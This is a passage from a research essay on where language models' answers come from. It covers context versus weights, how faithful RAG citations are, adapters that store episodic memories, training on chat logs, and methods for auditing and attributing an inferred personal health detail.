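Next the researchers took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one without. They copied the stored keys and values for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report then matched the run they were copied from. For example, a model whose document was about snow now reported that its answer had come from the document. The models were therefore basing their reports on information stored during the earlier computation.

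This differs from having an accurate record of the source. The researchers kept only runs that began with the expected answer and report, so the perfect scores show what controls the reports, not how often models report correctly. The expected report also isn't always known to be correct, because when the document and the weights both support "Paris", nobody knows which produced the answer. The stored numbers may indicate that the document contained a usable answer, that the model used it, or both.

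One result suggests that the reports are related to the source the model actually uses. In the two smaller models, changing the stored values along a particular direction reversed nearly all of the reports. The same change, applied while the model was still answering, also switched the source of the answer in 51–85% of cases, even though the instructions favoured the other source.

People also make mistakes about where their memories come from. In 1993 Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people usually infer a memory's source instead of retrieving a label for it. They rely on features such as how much visual detail the memory has or how much thinking they remember doing. Someone who has vividly imagined an event may therefore believe they saw it. The models' reports likewise depend on traces of earlier processing, and changing those traces can make the reports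 false.

### Whether citations show what the model used

Many systems that retrieve documents also cite them, but a citation can be correct without showing where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to cause it. If a model produces the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany from its weights and then cites a document that supports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

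Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. They copied a few words from each cited statement into a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and a more careful control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the original article was still available.

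Added words attracted the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan also showed why the control matters. When they added words to passages that an answer had already cited for something else, the model cited those passages somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time, compared with 100% without the added words.

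These tests show that a superficial match can lead the model to cite a source, but they don't prove that the original answer came from the weights. After the change, the cartoon summary contains part of the answer. Citing it is a poor choice when a better source is available, but the model may have taken the words from it.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, provide more direct evidence that citing and answering are partly separate. They compared the internal states of a Llama model when it had a relevant document and when it had an irrelevant one, and copied parts of one state into the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the main influences.

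The researchers then strengthened the components that favoured citing by 20%. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed whether the answers were right. The model can add a citation because of a matching name, so a user who sees a correct answer followed by a citation may wrongly assume that the model found the answer in the document.

### Removing the context and trying again

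A defender of the two-store picture can reply that an investigator doesn't need to rely on the model's own account, because they can delete the context, run the model again and compare the answers. If the first answer named a user's sister and the second doesn't, the name came from the context. Zhang and colleagues recommend a version of this comparison in their survey of model memory. They test the same questions with the weights alone, with documents retrieved from a fixed collection, and with live retrieval.

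This is a strong reply, and psychologists can't do anything similar with a person. Deleting the information from the context shows whether it made a difference and what the model can answer without it. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the investigator should repeat both runs or compare the probabilities directly. The investigator also has to delete any earlier answers in which the model used the information.

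A model's answer without context doesn't always show how much the weights contribute to its answer with context. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments on six models in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made them disregard learned answers in more than 60% of cases. Tao and colleagues found that replies contained much less learned material once the prompt included a few statements, even though the statements agreed with what the models had learned.

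An investigator can partly allow for this by replacing the document with an irrelevant one of the same length, which removes the information in question but keeps any effect of having a document at all. Deleting the document is the better test of what the model can do on its own.

A more basic difficulty arises when the two sources interact. Suppose a model has a document about France in its context and answers "Paris". Or suppose a user says their guest keeps kosher, and the model suggests a cheese lasagne without meat. The word "kosher" came from the context, and the rule against combining meat and dairy came from the weights. The table gives invented percentages for how often the model produces each answer.

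| Information available | "Paris" | Lasagne without meat |
|---|---|---|
| Context and learned knowledge | 95 | 90 |
| Learned knowledge only | 95 | 10 |
| Context only | 95 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |

Removing the context doesn't change the first answer, because the weights are enough to produce it. The document would also have been enough, so the model may still have used it. For the lasagne, removing the context lowers the figure by 80 points. The model needed the learned rule just as much, so the context alone doesn't account for those 80 points.

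The size of the interaction is

interaction = both − learned only − context only + neither

For "Paris" the interaction is 95 − 95 − 95 + 5 = −90, so either source could replace the other. For the lasagne it is 90 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 80, so the model needed both. If the interaction were zero, each source would add the same amount with or without the other, and an investigator could divide the credit between them.

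Running the model without the context provides only the first two rows. The other two require removing the knowledge from the weights, which researchers can't yet do cleanly. They can approximate this by using an invented country or dietary rule, so the model has nothing relevant to recall. But the conflict experiments suggest that models rely more on a document when its subject is unfamiliar, so the invented version may exaggerate how much the context would have contributed to the original answer.

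## How records of interactions end up in the weights

When an investigator deletes a conversation from the context window and runs the model again, comparing the two outputs isolates the effect of the conversation only if it isn't also in the weights. It won't be there on the day of the conversation, but it might be a year later, because developers can train models on records of past use in several ways. An influential theory of human memory describes a similar transfer, from a fast store of recent episodes to a slower one, and explains why the transfer has to be gradual.

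### Fast and slow learning in the brain

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus and nearby regions can store an experience after one or a few exposures. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes its connections only slightly with each exposure.

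An experience first produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex. The hippocampal system stores a compressed version, using a small number of neurons that respond to that particular combination of elements. If part of the pattern occurs again, the hippocampal system can complete it and send the whole pattern back to the neocortex. This replay can also happen during rest and sleep. Each replay changes the neocortex a little, until it can produce the memory without the hippocampal system.

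People with hippocampal damage often lose recent memories but keep old ones, and in severe cases the loss goes back 15 years or more. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats with later damage did much better. The human pattern could arise if the brain made two copies of each memory and the hippocampal copy faded sooner, but the rat results are hard to explain that way, because a memory that was older at the time of the damage should then never be recalled better than a newer one. Recordings from rats also showed that hippocampal neurons that had been active together during exploration tended to be active together again in sleep, though in 1995 there was little direct evidence that this replay reached the neocortex.

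McClelland and colleagues explained why the brain doesn't store everything in the neocortex straight away by pointing to artificial networks, in which learning one thing can overwrite another. Suppose a network has two weights, multiplies each by an input and adds the results. The input is (1, 1) for a robin and (1, 0) for a penguin, and the output should be 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. Training on the robin alone moves both weights from 0 to 0.5, which gives the right output. Training on the penguin alone then lowers the first weight to 0, which corrects the output for the penguin but reduces the output for the robin to 0.5.

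Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the training program alternates between the two birds in small steps, the weights settle at 0 and 1, and both outputs are right. McClelland and colleagues call this interleaved learning. They repeated an earlier simulation that trained a network for 500 passes on facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can grow, move and fly. Weight changes that suited many facts added up, while those that suited only one tended to cancel out, and the network came to represent similar things in similar ways. On this theory, the hippocampus holds on to new experiences so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed with everything else.

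McClelland and colleagues saw "no special distinction" between tasks that test episodic memory and tasks that test semantic memory, so their fast and slow systems do not correspond to the two. Their example is someone who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a family party for a grandfather's birthday. At first, memory of both Armstrong's words and the party depends on the hippocampal system. If later replays include the party, the neocortex can eventually hold that too. If Armstrong's words come up in many other settings without the party, only the words survive. In this theory, a slow store can therefore hold episodes, and the source of a memory disappears only if it is left out of the replays.

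In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) built a version of this theory in which language models stand for the neocortex. Their simulated hippocampus stores the gist of each episode and the details the language model was least likely to predict. The language model reconstructs episodes from this stored information and then trains on its reconstructions, so errors can enter at both stages. Over time, the simulated memories lost detail and moved towards what the model expected, as people's memories do. The mechanism can therefore produce human-like distortions, though other mechanisms might too.

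### Training on conversations

Developers train models on conversations in much the same way as on other text. They select logs, filter them, often remove names and other identifying details, and train the model on what remains. If people or other models rate the answers first, the model learns more about which kinds of answer to give than about what any user said.

The companies' terms determine which conversations they can use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumer chats unless the user switched a setting off, and both excluded business customers' chats by default. Under Anthropic's August 2025 terms, switching the setting off would keep a user's chats out of future training, but the data would remain in models already trained and in any training run already under way.

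That limit comes from the way training works. Each step computes

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

where the gradient depends on both the text and the old weights. Deleting the log removes the text but leaves its effect on the weights. Even if a developer had saved the exact change that one conversation made, subtracting it later wouldn't restore the model that would have existed without it, because every later step started from weights that already included the change.

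What remains in the weights from recorded interactions depends on the training. Experiments on single documents found that one remark in a huge collection usually leaves only a faint trace, but a habit shared by thousands of users can leave a strong one, without any record of which users had it.

Fine-tuning on a small set of records can preserve much more, although the format matters. In *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on short stories as plain text. When the stories were about a fictional character, the model almost always refused to answer questions about them. They had more success when they trained it to produce each story in reply to the request "Tell me a story that you memorized."

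Another method, context distillation, trains a model to behave as though a text were still in its context window. The developer runs the model with the text in place and records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. The developer then removes the text and trains the model to give the same probabilities without it. A common measure of the remaining difference is

difference = sum of p × ln(p / q)

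where p is a token's probability with the text and q is its probability without it. Suppose a model recommends a meatless lasagne 90% of the time after reading that the user has given up meat, and 10% of the time otherwise. If we treat the recommendation as a single choice between two options, the difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Training lowers it towards zero.

The model learns only what the practice questions bring out. If they are all about dinner, it may learn to leave out meat without learning that the user planned to start eating it again in June. Distillation can therefore lose the same details as a badly worded memory entry, and afterwards there is no entry for the user to correct. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that such methods are not much more effective than ordinary fine-tuning.

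### One adapter for each episode

To avoid overwriting, a developer can leave the original weights alone and put each new memory in its own small set of extra weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, does this by adding the product of two narrow matrices to a large one:

W = W₀ + UVᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and training changes only U and V. Their width, R, is the rank. The last feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million numbers. A rank-2 adapter for it has 2 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 36,864 numbers.

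Pan and colleagues gave this model 50 short accounts of events, one at a time, and trained a separate adapter on each. They also stored a key for each adapter, a list of numbers summarising what the account was about. When someone asks a question, a gate compares it with all the keys and gives each adapter a weight g between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The model then answers using

W = W₀ + g₁U₁V₁ᵀ + g₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

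so the adapter whose key best matches the question has the most influence.

One set of accounts described incidents in the life of a fictional character, such as a basketball game or a trip to the Swiss Alps. The other came from Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after all 50 accounts. The last column shows scores on a general knowledge test taken after training on the fictional stories.

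| Method | Fictional stories | Wikipedia events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 8.2 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuning on one account after another | 12.6 | 17.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, merging an adapter into the weights each time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning on all 50 accounts together | 54.8 | 76.9 | 60.6 |
| One adapter per account, with a gate | 72.5 | 78.0 | 61.8 |
| The same, writing out the account before answering | 80.7 | 84.7 | 61.8 |
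| Retrieving the text into the context window | 82.6 | 88.8 | 62.6 |

The second and third rows show catastrophic forgetting. After learning the accounts in sequence, the models often produced the most recent one regardless of the question. Training on all 50 together worked far better, as the theory of interleaved learning predicts. Separate adapters don't overwrite each other, so most of the forgetting that remained came from the gate, which gave the most weight to the right adapter for 85% of questions about the fictional stories and 88% of those about the Wikipedia events.

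These adapters are hard to fit into the two-store picture. They are weights, but each one holds a particular event, and someone can remove that event by deleting the adapter and its key without changing the model's general knowledge. They therefore pass two of the four tests for a store about as well as a log does. They do worse on time and source, because an adapter records a date only if the account mentions it, and nothing in it shows when the training took place. It also isn't clear that one exposure would be enough, because the researchers trained each adapter on the original account and nine paraphrases.

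Pan and colleagues compare the gate and adapters to the hippocampus, and the original weights to the cortex. Salehjahromi and colleagues caution against calling a part of a model an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. The comparison is most useful for describing how fast, separate storage is added to shared knowledge that was learned slowly. It is less useful for describing what is stored, because the adapters learned from finished written summaries of events that happened to someone else.

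The test was also small. Fifty accounts of about 42 words each would fit easily into a context window. The adapters had a rank of 128, so if they covered all three matrices in each of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, each adapter would use about 226 million numbers to store an account that takes up a few hundred bytes as text.

### How small an adapter can be

A real system would need much smaller adapters. In a companion paper, *A complementary learning system for continual episodic memory in large language models* (*eLife*, 2026), Pan, Hahami and two colleagues measured the smallest adapter that could memorise a text. Its size grew in proportion to the length of the text, even at rank 2. In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026), Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues then developed a theory of why this happens.

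They treat an episode as a sequence of tokens. At each position, the model has the tokens so far and has to rank the correct next one above every other token in its vocabulary. With an adapter on the last feed-forward matrix, the score of token n is

score = b(n) + h(n) · x

The first term, b(n), is the score from the original model. The adapter reduces everything the model has computed about the text so far to a short list of R numbers, x. It also has a list of R numbers for each token n, h(n). The second term is largest when the two lists point in the same direction.

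The adapter only has to give the correct token the highest score at each step, not reproduce an exact pattern of activity, so each token in the episode needs a roughly fixed number of parameters. In simulations with four news-related Wikipedia articles, each cut to 600 tokens, the smallest rank-2 adapters stored about 0.4 tokens per parameter, or one article in about 1,500 parameters. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, but vocabulary size has little effect because the length of text an adapter can hold falls only with the logarithm of that size.

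The pretrained model can already predict many of the words in a record, which leaves the adapter less to learn. In the sentence "I went to the grocery store yesterday after work to buy oat milk," the pretrained model ranks "store" first after "grocery", so the adapter has nothing to correct. After "buy", it ranks "some" first, and "oat" isn't among its ten most likely words, so the adapter has to make a larger correction.

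To measure this help, Stepanyants and colleagues compared the full model with one in which the adapter had to produce the scores alone. The margin is how far the right token wins by, on a scale set by the adapter. At rank 2, the lists h(n) for the tokens in the episode have to spread out around a circle when there is no pretrained model. The more of them there are, the closer together they lie, and the largest possible margin is about

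margin = 2π² / P²

where P is the number of different tokens. For 300 tokens this is about 0.0002. With the pretrained model, the margin was 0.22, roughly a thousand times as large. Across 104 articles, how predictable the text was to the original model explained 60% of the variation in the margin.

The margin matters because tokens are chosen with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called the temperature. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The chance of recalling a whole article without a mistake fell to one half at temperatures between 0.02 and 0.04 with the pretrained model, and at about 0.0002 without it. Even the higher range is low for an ordinary chatbot. In one example at 0.30, the model reproduced the opening of the article and then diverged from it, and at 0.50 it went wrong after the first word.

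Once the model left the stored sequence, it produced incoherent text. The adapter had learned to correct the model only at the positions in that one article and interfered everywhere else. This is why a system with many adapters needs a gate. The theory covers one episode at a time, so it doesn't predict how many adapters a gate could handle.

An adapter of this kind is a very incomplete record by itself. It holds corrections to one model's predictions, and most of the information needed to reconstruct the sentence about oat milk is in that model's general knowledge of how people talk about shopping. In Tulving's account, retrieval also combines a trace of the event with semantic memory. A log is different because anyone can read it without the model that took part in the conversation.

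### One adapter for a user's whole history

If every episode has its own adapter, storage grows with every conversation. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that instead updates a single adapter for each user. After every session, the system revises a fixed-size summary state, and a learned function converts that state into an adapter. Each update takes the same amount of work, regardless of how many sessions came before. When the user asks something, the system adds the adapter to the model's weights and retrieves relevant passages from the text of past sessions.

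The adapter has a fixed size, so it can't hold every detail of a growing history. It is meant to hold what runs through many sessions, such as the user's interests, how the people and things they mention are related, and which subjects keep coming up. Exact dates, names and figures come from the stored text, which the designers call an "episodic buffer". For example, the user's interest in meatless cooking might end up in the adapter, while the wedding in June would have to come from the buffer.

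This is close to the two-store picture, with general patterns in the weights and particular events outside them. But the general patterns here are about one person and come from logged conversations. An investigator who assumed that weights contain only public knowledge from pretraining would miss these patterns.

The designs also differ in whether deleting a record removes its influence. Deleting an adapter removes the memory if each episode has its own. If each user has a single adapter, a session deleted from the buffer still influences that adapter. To remove that influence, the operator would have to rebuild the adapter from the remaining sessions, which is possible only if their text still exists. A policy of deleting old logs for privacy could therefore make it impossible to remove one conversation's influence later.

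Stepanyants and colleagues suggest that a developer could then add an episode's adapter permanently to the original weights, replacing W₀ with W₀ + UVᵀ, a step that resembles the brain's transfer of memories to the neocortex. The model would behave exactly as it did with the adapter switched on, including any interference with other text, but nothing would mark the episode as separate any more. A developer who kept U and V could subtract UVᵀ again, but only before further training, which would adjust the other weights to the addition. Pan and colleagues propose a slower version, in which the model repeatedly recalls its stored episodes and trains on them while the developer phases out old adapters.

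### When context acts like a change in the weights

A context window can also have the same effect as a change in the weights. Suppose that a is the list of numbers that reaches a weight matrix W when the model processes a token without any context, and that adding a context changes it to a + d. The output with the context is

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Now leave the context out and change the matrix instead, by adding W d aᵀ/‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The output for the original input is

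(W + W d aᵀ/‖a‖²) a = Wa + W d (aᵀa)/‖a‖² = Wa + Wd

because aᵀa is the same as ‖a‖². The two outputs are identical. For this token, reading the context has exactly the same effect on the output of W as a particular change to W would have.

For example, let W be a single row of weights, (3, 1), with a = (2, 0) and d = (0, 4). The output is 6 without the context and 10 with it. The formula changes the weights to (5, 1), which produce 10 from the original input without the context.

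The match holds for one input at a time. If another token has the input (1, 1) and the context shifts it by the same d, the correct output is 8, but the changed weights give 6. In a real model the context shifts each token differently, so each token would need its own change to the weights. The stored matrix W never actually changes and is still (3, 1) when the conversation ends.

In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google applied this identity to the layers of a language model and argued that it may explain how models learn from examples in their context. The weight change has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, with U equal to Wd and V equal to a/‖a‖², which makes the comparison with fine-tuning attractive. However, the identity is true for any d, including random noise, so it can restate the effect of a helpful context as a change in the weights without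 explaining why the context was helpful. Explaining that requires showing how attention produces a useful d.

A single answer can't show whether a chatbot drew on its weights or on its context window. If the chatbot correctly names a user's sister, the name could have come from a note in the context window, but some change to the weights could have produced the same answer. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look at the system's files or test it with the context removed.

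### Learning the same facts from context or from training

Models usually make better use of a text in their context window than of the same text in their weights, although the two routes can give the same output for one token. The experiment with 50 accounts is a fair comparison, because the gate and the retrieval program used the same method to match questions to accounts. On the fictional stories, the model answered 82.6% of questions correctly with the text in its context window and 72.5% with the adapters alone. When it first wrote out the story from the adapter and then answered, its score rose to 80.7%. The adapters had evidently stored most of what the model needed, but the model used that information more reliably when it was in the context window.

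The gap can be larger when a question requires an inference. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is …" with A. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this with invented facts, so that pretraining couldn't help. Models generally handled reversals and simple chains of reasoning better when they had the facts in context than after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuned models could still reverse some facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

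Fine-tuning also worked better when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw out the inferences in context and then added them to the training data. This is a little like replay, in that the model trains on a reworked version of the material as well as the original. It also makes a fact's origin harder to trace, since the weights may store a statement that appears in no document or user message.

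Park (2026) argues in *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* that weights resemble implicit memory, which includes skills, habits and priming, rather than either episodic or semantic memory. Park bases this on the differences between training and human recall. Training changes the weights gradually, in response to errors, and spreads the changes over much of the network. The trained model then produces the next word automatically, without reconstructing any past episode.

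Park's comparison fits ordinary pretraining well, and it agrees with the earlier finding that a document's faint trace in the weights resembles priming. It fits the adapters less well. They also learn from errors, but each adapter keeps its episode separate, and the model can write out the whole account when asked about part of it. Learning in weights is also not always gradual. Orhan's models could recognise most sentences after training on them once. Developers usually train models the way Park describes, but they can train them differently if they want the weights to hold separate episodes.

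## Auditing what a deployed model knows

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a packing list for a week of walking in Norway, and the reply includes the line, "As you have type 1 diabetes, keep your insulin in your hand luggage." The user does have type 1 diabetes but can't remember telling the chatbot, and wants to know where this information came from and how to remove it.

The chatbot could have worked out the diagnosis from other things the user said, so the absence of the word "diabetes" from the logs doesn't show that the diagnosis is in the weights, even though the two-store picture might suggest it. Finding the word doesn't show that the chatbot got the diagnosis from the logs either, because they now include the chatbot's own reply, and a program may already have turned that reply into the memory entry "User has type 1 diabetes". Only a record from before the chatbot first mentioned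 the diagnosis can be the source of the diagnosis.

### Six possible origins

An auditor first needs a copy of everything the model received when it wrote the reply, including the developer's instructions, memory entries and retrieved passages, along with the model version and settings. The provider can save all this, but a user normally sees only part of it. Most of the tests below involve generating the reply many times.

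| Possible origin | Test | Access needed | A positive result shows | A negative result shows | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Delete every mention of the diagnosis and rerun | The full context | The mentions made the answer more likely | The model could give the answer without them | Other clues remain in the text |
| Saved memory | Remove the memory entries and rerun | The user's settings for a rough test, the provider's records for a full one | An entry contributed | The model didn't need the entries | The entry may record the chatbot's own guess |
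| Retrieved document | Swap it for an irrelevant document and rerun | A record of what the program retrieved | The document contributed | The model didn't need it, but may have used it | Another document contains the same fact |
| Training text | With an empty context, ask about the user by name, and compare with similar invented names | Anyone can ask, but only someone with the training data can look for the text | The weights link this name to the condition | The question didn't bring out a link | The model is describing a namesake |
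| Fine-tuning on conversations | Compare the model with its version from before that training | The provider's old models and training lists | Something in that training added the link | Any trace was too faint for this test | Other data in the same training caused the change |
| Inference | Remove clues such as "insulin", separately and then together | The full context | The clues helped to produce the diagnosis | The model didn't need these clues | The auditor misses a clue |

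If a memory entry and an email both contain the diagnosis, removing only one may change nothing, so it is safer to remove all the personal material at once and then restore it a piece at a time. If the diagnosis disappears from the replies when all the material is gone, the weights can't produce it alone. If it still appears, the auditor has to rule out a lucky guess, which is why the fourth test uses invented names for comparison.

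The wording of the question matters too. Morris and colleagues point out that people can get a language model to produce almost any text with the right prompt. "Does this person have type 1 diabetes?" names the diagnosis, so "What do you know about this person's health?" is a better test of what the model knows.

### Telling the model to ignore the conversation

Jacoby's process-dissociation equations seem to offer another way to separate the sources. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the conversation does mention the diagnosis, and the auditor asks the model what conditions the user has. It answers "type 1 diabetes" in 80% of trials when it may use the conversation, and in 20% when the auditor tells it to ignore the conversation. Then

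R = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

A = 0.20 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

R would be the model's controlled use of the conversation. A can't be assumed to be the contribution of the weights. If it were, the model should still give the diagnosis in half the trials after the auditor deletes the conversation, because R would then be zero and only A would be left.

If the auditor tries this and the figure is 1%, most of the 20% must also have come from the conversation, because the model failed to ignore text still in its context window. This is a realistic worry because some of Jeripity Venkata's models often followed a false document even when told to rely on their own knowledge. The instruction could also make a model avoid the subject of health, which would hide a diagnosis stored in its weights.

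Deleting the conversation is the better control because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions, but the auditor has to delete enough. Removing the word "diabetes" but leaving "insulin" tests only whether the model needed the first word, since it may still infer the condition.

### A diagnosis that nobody recorded

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory, which is a stored piece of what a user said, word for word or paraphrased, from inference, which is a conclusion about something the user never stated. For example, someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave hasn't described their job or their health, but a model can make plausible guesses about both.

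*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that a language model can infer personal attributes from what people write. The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, and people labelled each commenter's attributes, such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels. In one example, modelled on the real comments, someone complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

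Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, dates, names and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text with every detected place name removed. They checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found almost no sign of it. They point out that a model can memorise only what was in its training data but can draw inferences from any text it receives.

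Health was not one of their eight attributes. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites other studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from what people wrote.

The experiment closest to the user's case is in *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote memories for ten invented people and added records about one sensitive attribute at a time, such as diabetes, pregnancy or a low income. Five assistants then answered routine messages for these people, for example about a hotel booking. The researchers counted only the tasks that an assistant could complete without the sensitive records.

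They also varied how the memory described the attribute. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the attribute. For the last column, another model read only the reply and guessed the attribute once. That column gives its success rate minus its success rate in control runs where the memory had no sensitive records.

| What the memory contained | The reply named the attribute | The other model inferred it |
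|---|---|---|
| A plain statement, such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| Records, most of which named the attribute | 10.3 | 35.8 |
| The same records with the name taken out | 2.2 | 30.3 |

In the last row, the assistant sometimes named a condition that its memory didn't name. For example, one memory record was about tax deductions for insulin and glucose monitors. An auditor who searched the memory for "diabetes" would have found nothing. As with the kosher lasagne, which needed both a remark and a rule, the diagnosis came from combining the record with the model's general knowledge of what insulin is for.

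The last column also shows why searching the replies isn't enough. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol not to overshare, it never named the attribute, but the other model still inferred it in 14–21% of cases. For example, a request for a hotel fridge to store medication can suggest diabetes without mentioning it.

Two clues can also supply the same information, just as a document and the weights could each supply "Paris". If the user once mentioned insulin and, in another chat, a glucose sensor, either might be enough for the model to infer diabetes. An auditor who removed one clue at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

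Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that might help find such clues. It extracts factual observations from a user's exported ChatGPT history and generates inferences, each with a confidence score and links to the messages behind it. For example, it might infer a possible ongoing health problem from a message about waking up with a fever again.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users reviewed 215 inferences that a tool had made about them from their chat histories. They were more often curious than distressed, and most of their discomfort came from inferences that were wrong or that they thought the system should not have made. But the tool makes its own inferences and doesn't show which ones ChatGPT has made. If it linked a diabetes diagnosis to a message about insulin, the link would show that the user's history could support the diagnosis, but only rerunning the chatbot without that message would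 test whether it had used the message.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

If the model still links the user's name to diabetes when the context is empty, and doesn't do so for similar names, the link is in the weights. The auditor could delete the conversation and run the model again, but can't do the same with a training text, because it has no separate place in the weights. The equivalent test is to remove the text from the training data and train a new model. Zhang and colleagues did this with hundreds of small models, but doing it with a leading commercial model would be prohibitively expensive.

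The design by Ghosal and colleagues, which gives each source its own set of neurons, comes closest to a switch. They gave their model a prompt about Mr. Dursley of Privet Drive. The continuation mentioned Hogwarts when the Harry Potter neurons were on. When they were off, it was coherent but had no Harry Potter references. The design would work for a web page about the user only if the developer had set aside neurons for that page before training.

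For ordinary models, the simplest method is to search the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose 4.6 trillion tokens of training data are public. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the system can look up a phrase as you would look up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents containing each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

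A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The phrase "type 1 diabetes" must occur in a vast number of documents, and none of those matches would be evidence about this user. Matches also stop at the end of a sentence. If a web page named the user in one sentence and the next sentence was "She has type 1 diabetes", the program could match the second sentence but wouldn't connect it to her name.

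A lack of matches is weak evidence that the information wasn't in the training data, because the search can miss a paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem with code. On copied code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace handled very short passages but did much worse than a competing tool on passages longer than 15 tokens.

Influence functions are meant to find texts that affected an answer even if the wording differs. They estimate how the model's loss on the answer would change if the developer removed one training text and retrained. For an answer q and a training text z, the usual formula is

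influence = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(q) and g(z) are the gradients for the answer and the text, and H describes how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Suppose a model has two weights and H makes no difference. If g(q) is (1, 0), a text with the gradient (2, 0) scores 2, because it affects the weight that matters for the answer. A text with the gradient (0, 3) scores 0, even though it has a larger effect on the model. For real models, H is too large for exact calculations, so researchers approximate it.

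Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-scoring texts contain the relevant fact. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. On facts with enough support in Wikipedia, removing those sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the models could also have picked up the answers from related text. In a few cases, removing a fact helped with other questions. Without the sentences about Warsaw, a model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

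The researchers then took the facts that a model had learned only when those sentences were present, and checked whether influence functions could find the sentences. At best, 26% of the top ten results contained the fact for the Wikipedia model, and 35% did for a model trained on other text. With one method, 66% of the top results for the Wikipedia model mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. A search for the source of the user's diagnosis might therefore return pages that mention the user but not diabetes, or diabetes but not the user.

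Tracing a fact to its training documents is also harder when many of them contain it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. The attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when only one contained the fact, but found fewer than 10% of the documents when 50 did. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the question reduced its success to almost nothing.

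Part of the reason is that these methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens may state the fact. The usual loss makes things worse, because

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token. If the model has learned the word "diabetes" in a document so well that p is 0.99, only 1% of the log-odds signal remains. A well-learned fact therefore does more to hide its source. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35–72 percentage points.

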